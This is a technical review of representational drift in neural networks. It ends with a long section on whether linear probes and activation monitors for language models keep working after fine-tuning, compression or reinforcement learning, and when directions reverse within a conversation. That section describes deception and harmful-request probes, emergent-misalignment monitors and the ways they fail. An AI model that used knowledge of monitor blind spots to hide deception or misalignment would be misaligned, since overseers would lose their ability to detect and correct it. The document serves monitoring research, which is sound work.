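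In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) were concerned about spirals, in which the steps are short but the direction keeps turning. They trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with three separate loops. At later checkpoints, the updates shrank faster within each loop, and the angle between successive updates steadied at about 50 to 60 degrees. They propose stopping when the change in the update, $\|\Delta_i-\Delta_{i-1}\|$, is below a threshold twice in a row. This rule preserved prediction quality at thresholds where a rule based on update size did not, and it was faster than the KL rule.

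It is not obvious why the rule based on the difference between successive updates did better than the one based on their length. Two updates of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees differ by exactly that length, so at these angles both rules measure nearly the same thing. Requiring two small values in a row may account for part of the advantage. The difference rule would also fail on a slider, where successive updates are identical. Their difference is zero, so the rule would stop the loop while the state was still changing by the same amount at each step.

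A model can also make the opposite error and keep running after its answer is final because its state is still moving. Park and Rusch designed a network, QRR, whose output doesn't change if a token's state rotates in a particular way. Its stopping rule excludes that rotation and measures only the rest of the update. On hard Sudoku puzzles, QRR typically stopped after 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM, and it stopped on a wrong answer in 0.1 percent of cases instead of 8.9 percent. On mazes it stopped no earlier than FPRM. The rule is safe only because the rotation doesn't affect QRR's output. Huginn's closing layers don't guarantee this, so a rotation of its state could change the predicted word.

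## Representations that keep changing after performance settles

A looped model's state can keep changing after its answer is final. A network's weights can also keep changing after training has stopped improving its performance, which makes its representations drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) also requires the change to accumulate, so activity that fluctuates around a fixed average doesn't count as drift.

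### Many weights for one function

Behavior doesn't determine geometry, because the next layer can undo a change in the hidden activity. In a two-layer linear network with hidden activity $h=W_1x$ and output $W_2h$, this works for any invertible matrix $Q$:

$$W_1\to QW_1,\qquad W_2\to W_2Q^{-1}$$

The dot product of two hidden patterns, $h_i^\top h_j$, then becomes $h_i^\top Q^\top Q\,h_j$. If $Q$ is a rotation, $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix and the dot product stays the same. Otherwise the geometry generally changes.

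In the four-point example from the first section, let the readout $W_2=(1,0)$ give +1 for A and −1 for B. The readout becomes (0,1) after the 90-degree rotation and (1/3, 0) after the threefold stretch, so the output stays the same in both cases. But the old decoder fails after the rotation, and the stretch lowers linear CKA to 0.78.

Weight decay would undo the stretch but has no effect on the rotation, because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If $W_1$ starts as the identity matrix, that sum is 3 both before and after the rotation, but about 10.1 after the stretch.

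*Not all solutions are created equal* works this out for all weights that reach the lowest training error in a two-layer linear network. It describes four types of solution, which differ in what they minimize besides training error. In the table, $H$ is the hidden activity for all training inputs.

| Solution | Also minimizes | Similarity matrix of hidden activity |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost arbitrary |
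| Least-squares | $\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$ | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | $\|H\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$ | determined by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | $\|W_1\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$ | determined by the training data |

The two minimum-norm types allow only rotations and reflections. The other two also allow stretching, and the hidden layer can carry input that the task doesn't need, as long as the readout cancels it.

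The paper simulated random walks among least-squares solutions and among both minimum-norm types. The similarity matrices of the least-squares networks fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function, while those of the minimum-norm networks stayed fixed. A decoder fitted at the start can fail in either case, but in the minimum-norm networks, rotating or reflecting the decoder in the same way as the representations would repair it.

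One reason why a network might end up with a minimum-norm solution is noise in its weights. If the weights are off by small random amounts $\Xi_1$ and $\Xi_2$, the output is off by about

$$\Xi_2h+W_2\Xi_1x$$

The first term grows with the hidden activity and the second with the readout weights, so solutions with minimum representation norm are affected least. Noise in the inputs instead favors least-squares solutions, which barely constrain the geometry. Low error on new data doesn't determine the geometry either.

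These proofs cover only linear networks, but hidden activity in ReLU networks can also change while the predictions stay the same. The same researchers trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then used an optimizer to adjust its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants, while the predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same. Because the optimizer was set up to produce this result, the experiment shows that such changes are possible, but not that they happen in ordinary training.

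### How training noise drives the drift

Equivalent solutions make drift possible, but something has to move the weights between them. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, show that ordinary training can do this. Stochastic gradient descent computes each update from a few examples, so updates keep varying at random even when the average gradient is zero. Their network was linear and was trained to reproduce its input, one example at a time. Weight decay limited $Q$ to rotations and reflections.

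The weight settings that solve the task equally well form a surface in the space of possible weights. If an update pushes the weights off this surface, the loss rises and later updates move them back, so the lengths of the hidden patterns and the angles between them only fluctuate around fixed values. Moving along the surface doesn't change the loss, so later updates don't correct it. These small steps add up to a random walk, and the hidden patterns slowly rotate together.

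The walk is slow because it depends on the noise twice. The gradient for a single example has a component along the surface only when the weights are off the surface, and that component is proportional to their distance from it. With learning rate $\eta$, that distance is typically proportional to $\sqrt\eta$, so a step along the surface is proportional to $\eta\sqrt\eta$. The squares of the steps add up in a random walk, so the drift rate per update is proportional to $\eta^3$, and halving the learning rate cuts it to an eighth.

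Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also found that the representation of a frequently presented input drifts more slowly. Recordings from the piriform cortex, which processes smells, had shown the same for familiar odors.

As a representation drifts, performance stays constant only if the readout adjusts with it. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* tests this by freezing the readout of a trained network while its hidden weights drift at random with no learning signal. The network's error on new data rose considerably, while the error of a network that kept learning in both layers stayed low.

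A random walk may also be only the last phase of drift. *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* distinguishes three overlapping phases. The network first learns the task quickly, then drifts in a consistent direction along the low-loss surface (towards sparser activity in the paper's simulations), and finally drifts with no consistent direction. The CCA directions still changing in LSTMs when performance leveled off could belong to either of the later phases.

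### Input that the task ignores

How fast a representation drifts depends partly on input that the network has learned to ignore. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found this in four kinds of linear network. The simplest has one layer and follows Oja's rule, a learning rule that finds the directions in which the input varies most. The network has $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, so it keeps $m$ directions and ignores the other $n-m$. Let $x_\parallel$ be the part of an input in the kept directions and $x_\perp$ the rest. Once the network has found a solution $W$, its next update is

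$$\Delta W=\eta\,W x_\parallel x_\perp^\top$$

The update is zero unless the input contains both parts. The ignored part does not affect the output, but it still disturbs the weights.

If the kept directions have variance 1 and the ignored ones a small variance $\lambda$, the drift rate of a representation is

$$D\approx\frac{\eta^3\lambda^2}{8}(m-1)(n-m)$$

Doubling the variance of the irrelevant input therefore quadruples the drift rate. The factor $m-1$ is the number of directions a pattern can rotate towards, and $n-m$ is the number of ignored input directions. Adding outputs gives the patterns more directions to rotate towards but leaves less ignored input to cause drift, so drift should be fastest at an intermediate number of outputs and stop when $m=n$. Pashakhanloo confirmed this on MNIST images reduced to 20 dimensions, where drift rose with the number of outputs and then fell to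 zero at 20.

Irrelevant input is not always the main cause of drift. In a two-layer network trained on given targets, some drift occurs even without irrelevant input, which only adds to it. Both amounts are proportional to the fourth power of the weight decay, so this kind of drift disappears without weight decay. This is probably because the network can then fit every example exactly, which leaves no gradient to change its weights.

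Random noise added directly to the weights, by contrast, makes drift rise steadily with the number of outputs. This drift is equally fast in all directions, whereas drift from learning is generally faster in some directions than in others. Experimenters could use these differences to find out which kind of noise dominates in a brain or a network.

### Whether similarities between inputs drift too

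In all these linear networks with noisy training, the patterns rotate while the similarities between inputs stay the same. Eppler, Galella and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random network structure stabilizes neural manifolds* that we should expect this from random connections in general. When they simulated drift by rewiring random networks, the activity changed substantially while the similarities stayed the same.

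Suppose each unit is on or off depending on the sign of a random weighted sum of the input values, with normally distributed weights. The chance that a unit responds the same way to two inputs depends only on the angle between them, and at 60 degrees it is 2/3. Replacing all the weights with new random ones changes how each unit responds, but about two-thirds of the units still respond the same way to both inputs. This share varies between random networks by about half a percentage point with 10,000 units and by about 15 points with ten.

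The result therefore depends on having many units. Eppler (2026), in *Network structure stabilizes neural manifolds under representational drift*, states that the network must be sufficiently random or high-dimensional, with an output space large enough to represent the similarities faithfully. When deep networks continued training after their performance had leveled off, activity changed in every layer, and more in deeper layers, but similarities were "largely preserved".

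Eppler and colleagues suggest that training on high-dimensional inputs produces connections that behave statistically like random ones. The deep network results are consistent with that but don't establish it. In a linear network with minimum weight norm, the training data alone determine the similarity matrix, and the weights don't have to look random.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found networks in which the similarity matrix itself drifts, with no change in function. Their inputs are points on a circle, and the network has to reproduce them. A hidden layer of four ReLU units is enough. For an input at angle $\theta$, unit $i$ has the activity

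$$h_i=\max\big(0,\ \cos(\theta-\theta_i-\varphi)\big)$$

where the $\theta_i$ are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and $\varphi$ is an offset that all units share. Subtracting the activity of one unit from that of the opposite unit gives the input's position along one axis, and the other two units give its position along the perpendicular axis. A readout can therefore recover the input perfectly at any offset. If the inputs are spread evenly around the circle, training has no reason to prefer one offset over another.

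When the four points of the square are the inputs and the offset is 0, each input activates a different unit, and the hidden patterns are all equally far apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron. With an offset of 45 degrees, each input activates two units and shares one with each neighbor. The dot product between neighbors rises from 0 to 0.5, and the patterns form a flat square. Linear CKA between the two arrangements is 0.82. No rotation turns a tetrahedron into a square, so the geometry itself has changed. As training continued, the offset drifted and the similarity matrix changed with it.

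How much the similarities can change depends on how many units respond to each input. If every unit covers half the circle and their number $n$ is a multiple of four, the largest change in cosine similarity between any two inputs is

$$\frac2n\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

The change in similarity is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and less than 0.001 for 100. Each similarity is an average over the units, so the exact position of any one matters less when there are more of them. If each unit covers a narrower range, fewer units respond to any given input and the changes are larger again.

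Training can reduce the number of units that matter, so counting units isn't enough. In one network of 15 units, noisy training lined up the weights along four directions. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four units. In both cases, the similarity matrix again depended on the offset.

These conditions explain most of the disagreement. Eppler and colleagues describe networks with many units that respond in different ways, so the similarities average out. The similarity matrix can drift if the inputs have a continuous symmetry, the units are nonlinear and few of them effectively respond to each input. Pashakhanloo's earlier ring network, which had ten hidden units, falls between these two cases. Its similarity matrix looked stable while the units' preferred angles changed. The formula gives 0.10 for eight units and 0.04 for twelve, so some variation in the ten-unit network's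 matrix would have been easy to miss.

The effect also occurs with images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce a single handwritten character at 180 rotation angles. CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew (correlation −0.91), but reconstruction error was unrelated to the offset. So a lower CKA at constant performance doesn't necessarily mean that a network has found a different way to solve its task.

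It is uncertain how often this matters in ordinary networks. The equivalence holds only if the data look the same after the transformation and the task treats them the same way. For example, if upright images are special, the task favors some offsets over others. One could look for the transition by training copies of one network with increasing penalties on activity, continuing after performance levels off, and checking when the similarity matrix begins to drift.

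### Old representations during new learning

In the studies described so far, the data stayed the same throughout. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, followed the representation of an old task while a network learned new ones. They trained a convolutional image classifier (ResNet-18) on 20 tasks in a row, each with five kinds of image, and a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks, such as comparing stimuli after a delay. After each task they saved a checkpoint and ran the same held-out inputs from the first task through it. They repeated each condition with ten networks.

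The classifier's drift depended on how the training method protected old knowledge. Training on each new task alone quickly erased what the network had learned from earlier ones. Experience replay, which mixes in stored examples from old tasks, preserved that knowledge best, but the network's representations of the first task's images still became steadily less similar to the original ones as more tasks were added. Learning without Forgetting, which penalizes changes in the network's outputs for old classes, led to less drift than replay. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes in weights that mattered for earlier tasks, nearly froze the representations, but the network then learned new tasks poorly.

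This agrees with a prediction by van der Veldt and colleagues that drift is compatible only with methods that don't explicitly prevent changes to the weights. The comparison is imperfect because the network with frozen representations also learned much less. Si and Qin treat it as an extreme reference case, not a matched control. Later tasks also came with more training, so the effect of the number of tasks can't be separated from that of the number of updates.

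Under replay, the similarities between images, compared using CKA, were much more stable than the individual patterns. Later layers changed faster than early ones. Both findings match what Eppler and colleagues saw in networks that continued training on the same data.

Nearly all the accuracies of the recurrent network trained with replay stayed at 95 percent or higher. Between the first and last checkpoints, the units' average activity over a trial correlated at about 0.63, the full sequence of hidden states at 0.59, and the time courses of single units at about 0.43. Si and Qin conclude that the timing of a unit's activity is less stable than its average level. That may be right, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because their chance levels differ. Two unrelated units can have similar time courses because both respond when the stimulus appears.

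To test whether drift helps a network learn, Si and Qin added a penalty to replay that kept the first task's activity near its original values in the last two stages of the classifier. A stronger penalty reduced drift without lowering accuracy on the first task, but accuracy on new tasks fell. This is good evidence that holding activity in place impairs learning of new tasks, but weaker evidence that drift itself is useful, since the penalty also restricts weight changes that new tasks may need. The penalty prevents harmless rotations too, whereas a penalty on changes in the similarity matrix would allow them and might interfere less with new tasks.

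### Winding paths and later drift

The way a representation forms may also help predict how much it will drift later. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, measures how winding its path is. At each checkpoint, let $\rho$ be the covariance matrix of the hidden units, divided by the total variance. The distance between two checkpoints is their Bures distance:

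$$d(\rho,\sigma)=\sqrt{2-2\,\mathrm{tr}\sqrt{\sqrt\rho\,\sigma\sqrt\rho}}$$

The tortuosity of a path through checkpoints $0$ to $K$ is its length divided by its net displacement:

$$\tau=\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}d(\rho_k,\rho_{k+1})}{d(\rho_0,\rho_K)}$$

A direct path has a tortuosity of 1. A path that goes three units forward and two back has a length of 5, a displacement of 1 and a tortuosity of 5.

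Krishnagopal trained small networks to classify lists of ten random numbers by the signs of the first one, two, three or four. Each task was run with 30 random seeds, for 120 runs in total. Each run lasted 180 epochs, followed by 30 more in which Krishnagopal measured drift. Among networks with the same task, those whose representations took more winding paths drifted more afterwards. Each additional standard deviation of tortuosity, the measure of winding, was associated with 0.87 standard deviations more drift (p = 0.0009). Net displacement did not predict drift (p = 0.885). Tortuosity also predicted how far the representation moved when Krishnagopal slightly changed the trained weights at random, though less strongly (0.51).

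Unfinished training may explain the result. A network that is still changing quickly at epoch 180 has probably accumulated a longer path, and it will probably also change more in the next 30 epochs. Each training update used all the examples, so the drift can't come from the sampling noise that drives the random walks above. Measuring tortuosity only over the first half of training, or controlling for speed in the last few epochs, would test this explanation.

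The Bures distance also detects only some kinds of drift because, like effective rank, it doesn't depend on which input has which pattern. In the four-point example, the rotation and the swap both give a distance of 0, and the threefold stretch gives 0.46. It does detect a rotation if the cloud of points is longer in some directions than in others.

Krishnagopal also built an optimizer that limits how far each update moves the representation. At similar accuracy, the representation followed a path 29 percent less winding than it did with Adam, a standard optimizer. Comparing later drift in networks trained with each optimizer would help show whether a winding path causes instability or only accompanies it.

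## Whether fixed probes and directions stay valid

Developers increasingly monitor language models with linear probes, for example to flag harmful requests or signs of deception. They fit a probe to one version of a model and may keep using it after they fine-tune or compress the model. Drift in the model's internal geometry can then make the probe fail, even if the model behaves as before.

A fixed probe can fail in three ways. The information may have disappeared from the network's activity, it may have moved to another direction, or the probe's scores may have shifted so that the old threshold is wrong. Suppose a probe with $w=(1,0)$ and $b=0$ flags every input that scores above 0. At first it flags A, at (1,0), but not B, at (−1,0).

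| Failure | A and B after the change | Old probe's scores | New threshold | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gone | (0,0) and (0,0) | 0 and 0 | fails | fails |
| Information moved | (0,1) and (0,−1) | 0 and 0 | fails | works |
| Threshold out of date | (3,0) and (1,0) | 3 and 1 | works | works |

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is still 1 in the last row, where the probe flags every example.

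### After compression and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions of both models. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2 percent of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, did so in 43 percent of tests, and in 54 percent when the base model was quantized.

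Probes for personal information had drops of that size most often, in 57 percent of tests. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information from text. But retraining a behavior doesn't necessarily break the probe for it. Some of the fine-tuning was on refusals, yet probes that distinguish unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes had such drops in only 8 percent of tests.

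The 2,520 tests are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would be, because the five probes in each setting learned from overlapping samples of the same data, and most LoRA adapters are counted twice, once kept separate and once merged into the weights. The main fine-tuning results come from four training runs per model.

In most cases the information had moved. When Duan fitted new probes in 42 of the settings, they typically recovered 98 percent of the lost AUROC.

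### Directions before and after reinforcement learning

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) measured how far such a direction moves by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained further with reinforcement learning on grade-school math. In each layer, the direction $d$ is the average hidden state for 200 math problems minus the average for 200 factual questions of similar length.

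The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 over the 28 layers. It was high in the first layers, fell to 0.17 about halfway up and then partly recovered. The weight vectors of separately trained probes gave nearly the same average, 0.445. The hidden states changed more with depth. One minus the average cosine between the old and new states for the same prompt was 0.013 at layer 1 and 0.511 at layer 28. New probes still separated the two groups perfectly.

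A cosine of 0.45 doesn't by itself mean that the old direction has stopped working. Along the old direction, the gap between the new group averages is

$$\frac{d_{\text{old}}}{\|d_{\text{old}}\|}\cdot d_{\text{new}}=\|d_{\text{new}}\|\cos(d_{\text{old}},d_{\text{new}})$$

so 45 percent of the gap remains. Suppose both groups are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. If the full gap is six standard deviations, AUROC falls only from almost 1 to 0.97. If it is three, AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.83. Nabi didn't score the new model with the old direction, which would have settled the matter.

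For comparison, two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude, so the measured cosine means that much of the old direction remained. But a cosine of 1 is too strict a standard for stability. Many directions separate groups this distinct, so even within the original model, the difference of averages and the probe's weight vector had an average cosine of only 0.85. A classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.991, so the direction may have more to do with mathematical vocabulary than with reasoning.

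### Repairing an old probe without labels

If the information has only moved, one can map the new activity back to the old. Run the same texts through both versions of the model, and let $h_i$ be the old hidden state for text $i$ and $h'_i$ the new one. Then find the matrix $A$ and offset $c$ that minimize

$$\sum_i\|Ah'_i+c-h_i\|^2$$

The old probe reads $Ah'+c$ in place of $h'$. For a linear probe, this is the same as changing its weights and offset:

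$$w\cdot(Ah'+c)+b=(A^\top w)\cdot h'+(w\cdot c+b)$$

With a least-squares fit, these are the same weights and offset one would get by training a new linear probe to predict the old probe's scores. The repair therefore needs no labels, but it also copies the old probe's mistakes.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) tested this, mainly with small transformers trained on templated stories. Old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map like the one above, fitted to about 7,000 pairs of hidden states, restored them in all nine cases. Three of these were later checkpoints of the same network, and six were pairs of networks trained from different seeds.

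A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Nearly full recovery also required stretching or mixing along 16 to 64 directions, so the distances between hidden states had changed too. In the linear networks of the previous section, weight decay limited drift to rotations and reflections, but that evidently doesn't carry over to these transformers. But Dingeto compared the types of map in only three cases, and only one of those involved drift within a single network, while the other two involved different seeds.

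The repair also worked on larger models. Duan tested it in 216 settings, of which 111 had a stale probe, and realignment fixed all 111. A probe had to regain only half of its lost AUROC to count as fixed, but recovery was often nearly complete. Probes for personal information scored 0.855 before the update and between 0.853 and 0.861 after realignment. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes much worse.

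Realignment is best suited to properties of the text, such as whether it contains a phone number, because these are the same for both versions of the model. If fine-tuning has made a model deceptive on prompts it used to answer honestly, the old hidden states are the wrong target, because a map fitted to them would lead the probe to classify the new answers as honest.

Refitting a probe also can't restore information that is gone. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with extra linear classifiers that forced it to keep certain words readable from a middle layer. New probes could then identify which of 64 words had occurred eight tokens earlier with 99 percent accuracy. After training continued without the extra classifiers, accuracy fell to 32 percent within 250 steps and to 17 percent by step 2,000, close to the accuracy for a model trained without them. A new probe was fitted for each measurement,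 so a change in the direction that encodes the words can't explain the drop. A nonlinear probe might still have found some of the information.

### Probes that forecast benchmark scores

Some probes stay valid much longer. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict from a model's activity on a question how likely the model is to answer correctly. The model doesn't have to write out its answers, so evaluation during pretraining is faster. For OLMo 3 7B, a round took about 3 minutes instead of 47.

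A probe trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3's pretraining had an average AUROC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the last one. For Apertus-8B, the AUROC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by step 2,627,000, while a new probe trained at that later step reached 0.786. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between hidden states and correct answers is an invariant property of the architecture.

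Question difficulty is a simpler explanation for much of this. Difficulty strongly affects whether a model answers correctly, and hard questions tend to stay hard throughout training. A probe that has learned to recognize hard questions can therefore keep ranking questions well even if it doesn't detect changes in the model. Training a probe on the question text alone would show how much of the score comes from difficulty.

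A test with damaged models fits this explanation. When Liu and colleagues added strong noise to OLMo 3's weights at step 800,000, the model's actual average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292. The probe's predicted average fell only from 0.516 to 0.456, less than a third as much. The probe still ranked questions almost as well, with AUROC falling from 0.789 to 0.760, but its predicted scores were on average much too high, much as in the example with an outdated threshold.

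The probes also differ in design. They are small transformers that take hidden states from every layer as input, so they can combine many cues and don't rely on a single direction. Linear probes did poorly on the task from the start, with an AUROC of 0.581 at step 800,000. The results therefore don't show that linear directions stay valid during pretraining.

### Monitoring fine-tuning with seven directions

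Fixed directions can be useful even if their meaning changes. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses them to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions.

Their June 2026 monitor has seven directions, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each is the difference between the original model's average hidden states under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to do the opposite. At checkpoint $k$, they average the hidden states for 115 neutral prompts to get $\bar h^{(k)}$ and measure the shift along each direction $d_t$:

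$$\Delta s_t=(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)})\cdot d_t$$

For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a regression then predicts the share of misaligned answers from the seven shifts. The directions serve only as axes for measuring movement, so the honesty direction doesn't have to represent honesty in the fine-tuned model, as long as similar kinds of training keep moving the activity in similar ways.

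On 468 checkpoints from datasets that the regression had not seen, the monitor's AUROC was 0.989. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent of safe ones. With seven random directions instead, it missed 44 percent of dangerous checkpoints, and with seven directions for traits such as humor and formality, it missed 37 percent. However, the checkpoints come from only 36 training runs. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor usually reacted at the same checkpoint as the behavioral test, so it gave little advance warning.

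The total distance that the average hidden state had moved gave an AUROC of 0.959 alone. The monitor could therefore have been detecting mostly how much fine-tuning had changed the model, whether or not the change was harmful. To check, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with harmless ones.

Harmless fine-tuning also caused large drift along the seven directions, 72 percent as large as the drift from dangerous fine-tuning in LLaMA and 65 percent as large in Qwen. But the models trained on harmless answers gave misaligned responses less than 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 7 to 26 percent for the others, so an alarm based only on the amount of drift would be unreliable. The monitor distinguished the two kinds of fine-tuning fairly well, missing 6.2 percent of dangerous checkpoints with 0.9 percent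 false alarms. This is good evidence that the pattern of drift across the seven directions matters as well as the amount.

The threshold is the monitor's main weakness. When all weights were fine-tuned instead of using LoRA, AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitor missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, which is unsurprising because it measures change from the starting point. Recalibration didn't fully solve the problem.

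### Shesha and its comparison with CKA

Shesha is a proposed measure of how consistently different units reflect the same geometry. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, defines it in terms of random splits of the units into two halves, $A$ and $B$. Each half gives a table of cosine distances between all pairs of inputs, $D^{(A)}$ or $D^{(B)}$. The score is the rank correlation $\rho_s$ between the two tables, averaged over splits:

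$$S(X)=\mathbb E_{A,B}\left[\rho_s\left(D^{(A)},D^{(B)}\right)\right]$$

A Shesha score near 1 means that either half of the units gives roughly the same ordering of distances. The score depends on the choice of axes. When Raju rotated a representation so that each unit corresponded to one principal direction, Shesha fell from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA with the original stayed at 1.

Shesha describes a single representation and doesn't compare two, so its score can stay the same when old probes break. The score is sensitive to rotation, which can also make old probes fail. But shuffling the order of the units would break most fixed probes and leave the score unchanged. Two checkpoints can also both score 0.9 with unrelated geometries.

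In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) nevertheless claims that Shesha detects drift better than CKA. Across 23 pairs of models, nearly all of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version, drift averaged 25.1 percent by Shesha and 12.9 percent by CKA. A second test added increasing noise to 26 text-embedding models. In 73 percent of them, Shesha reached 5 percent drift before CKA did.

For these results, Raju computed drift as one minus the rank correlation between the full distance tables of the two versions. Unlike the split-half measure, this doesn't divide the units. Rotations don't affect full tables of cosine distances, so sensitivity to rotation can't explain the advantage.

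The two percentages are also on different scales. A CKA of 0.871 means 12.9 percent drift when subtracted from 1, but 33 percent on the angular scale from the first section. The amount of change that a fixed 5 percent threshold allows therefore also depends on the scale. On comparisons that don't depend on scale, Shesha and CKA perform almost equally well. In the noise test, the rank correlation with lost accuracy was 0.927 for Shesha and 0.937 for CKA. For detecting small LoRA changes, the AUROC was 0.990 for Shesha and 0.987 for CKA, and the false alarm rates were the same.

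Some of the measured drift may come from the inputs. Raju wrapped the prompts in a chat template if a model had one, so a base model and its tuned version may have received different text. The case that Shesha detects drift better than CKA is so far weak and comes from a single author. The more recent version of *Geometric Stability* makes the narrower claim that Shesha complements CKA. Shesha may help predict how much a probe's accuracy depends on which units are available. When the analysis controlled for how well the features suited the task, higher Shesha was associated with less variable probe accuracy on five of six image datasets.

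### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A direction can also stop working while the weights stay fixed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (January 2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues reported this for factuality in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in, recorded its activity at the answer, and trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones.

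After the model was told it was "opposite day" and saw two questions deliberately answered wrongly, the first version of the classifier scored false answers as more factual than true ones. It had apparently learned which answer was expected. Adding opposite-day examples to its training data to correct this gave a direction that separated true from false answers with or without the opposite-day prompt.

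Even this direction reversed during some conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious, and in another the model made claims about chakras and finally described itself as a god. False answers came to score higher than true ones on questions about the topic under discussion, but the direction kept working for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. Other models or people had written these conversations, but the model's own replies in a similar conversation had much the same effect.

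The model's answers changed in a similar way. It answered 78 percent of the chakra questions correctly with no prior conversation and 0 percent correctly after the conversation, while its accuracy on general science questions fell from 99 to 95 percent. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about consciousness, the direction flipped back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the direction follows the role the model is playing, and they don't conclude that its underlying knowledge has changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations, which fits this view.

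A single realignment map for the whole conversation is unlikely to repair the probe. After a weight update, one map can work for all inputs if their activity has shifted in the same way. In this conversation, the map would have to reverse the probe's direction for questions about chakras but leave it unchanged for questions about sound. A lie detector based on that direction would be most likely to fail on the topics where the conversation had misled the model.

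Steering has a similar problem. In a separate experiment, pushing the model's activity along a fixed direction before it answered sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and chose several of them because they push a model into an unusual role, so it is unknown how often directions reverse in ordinary use.
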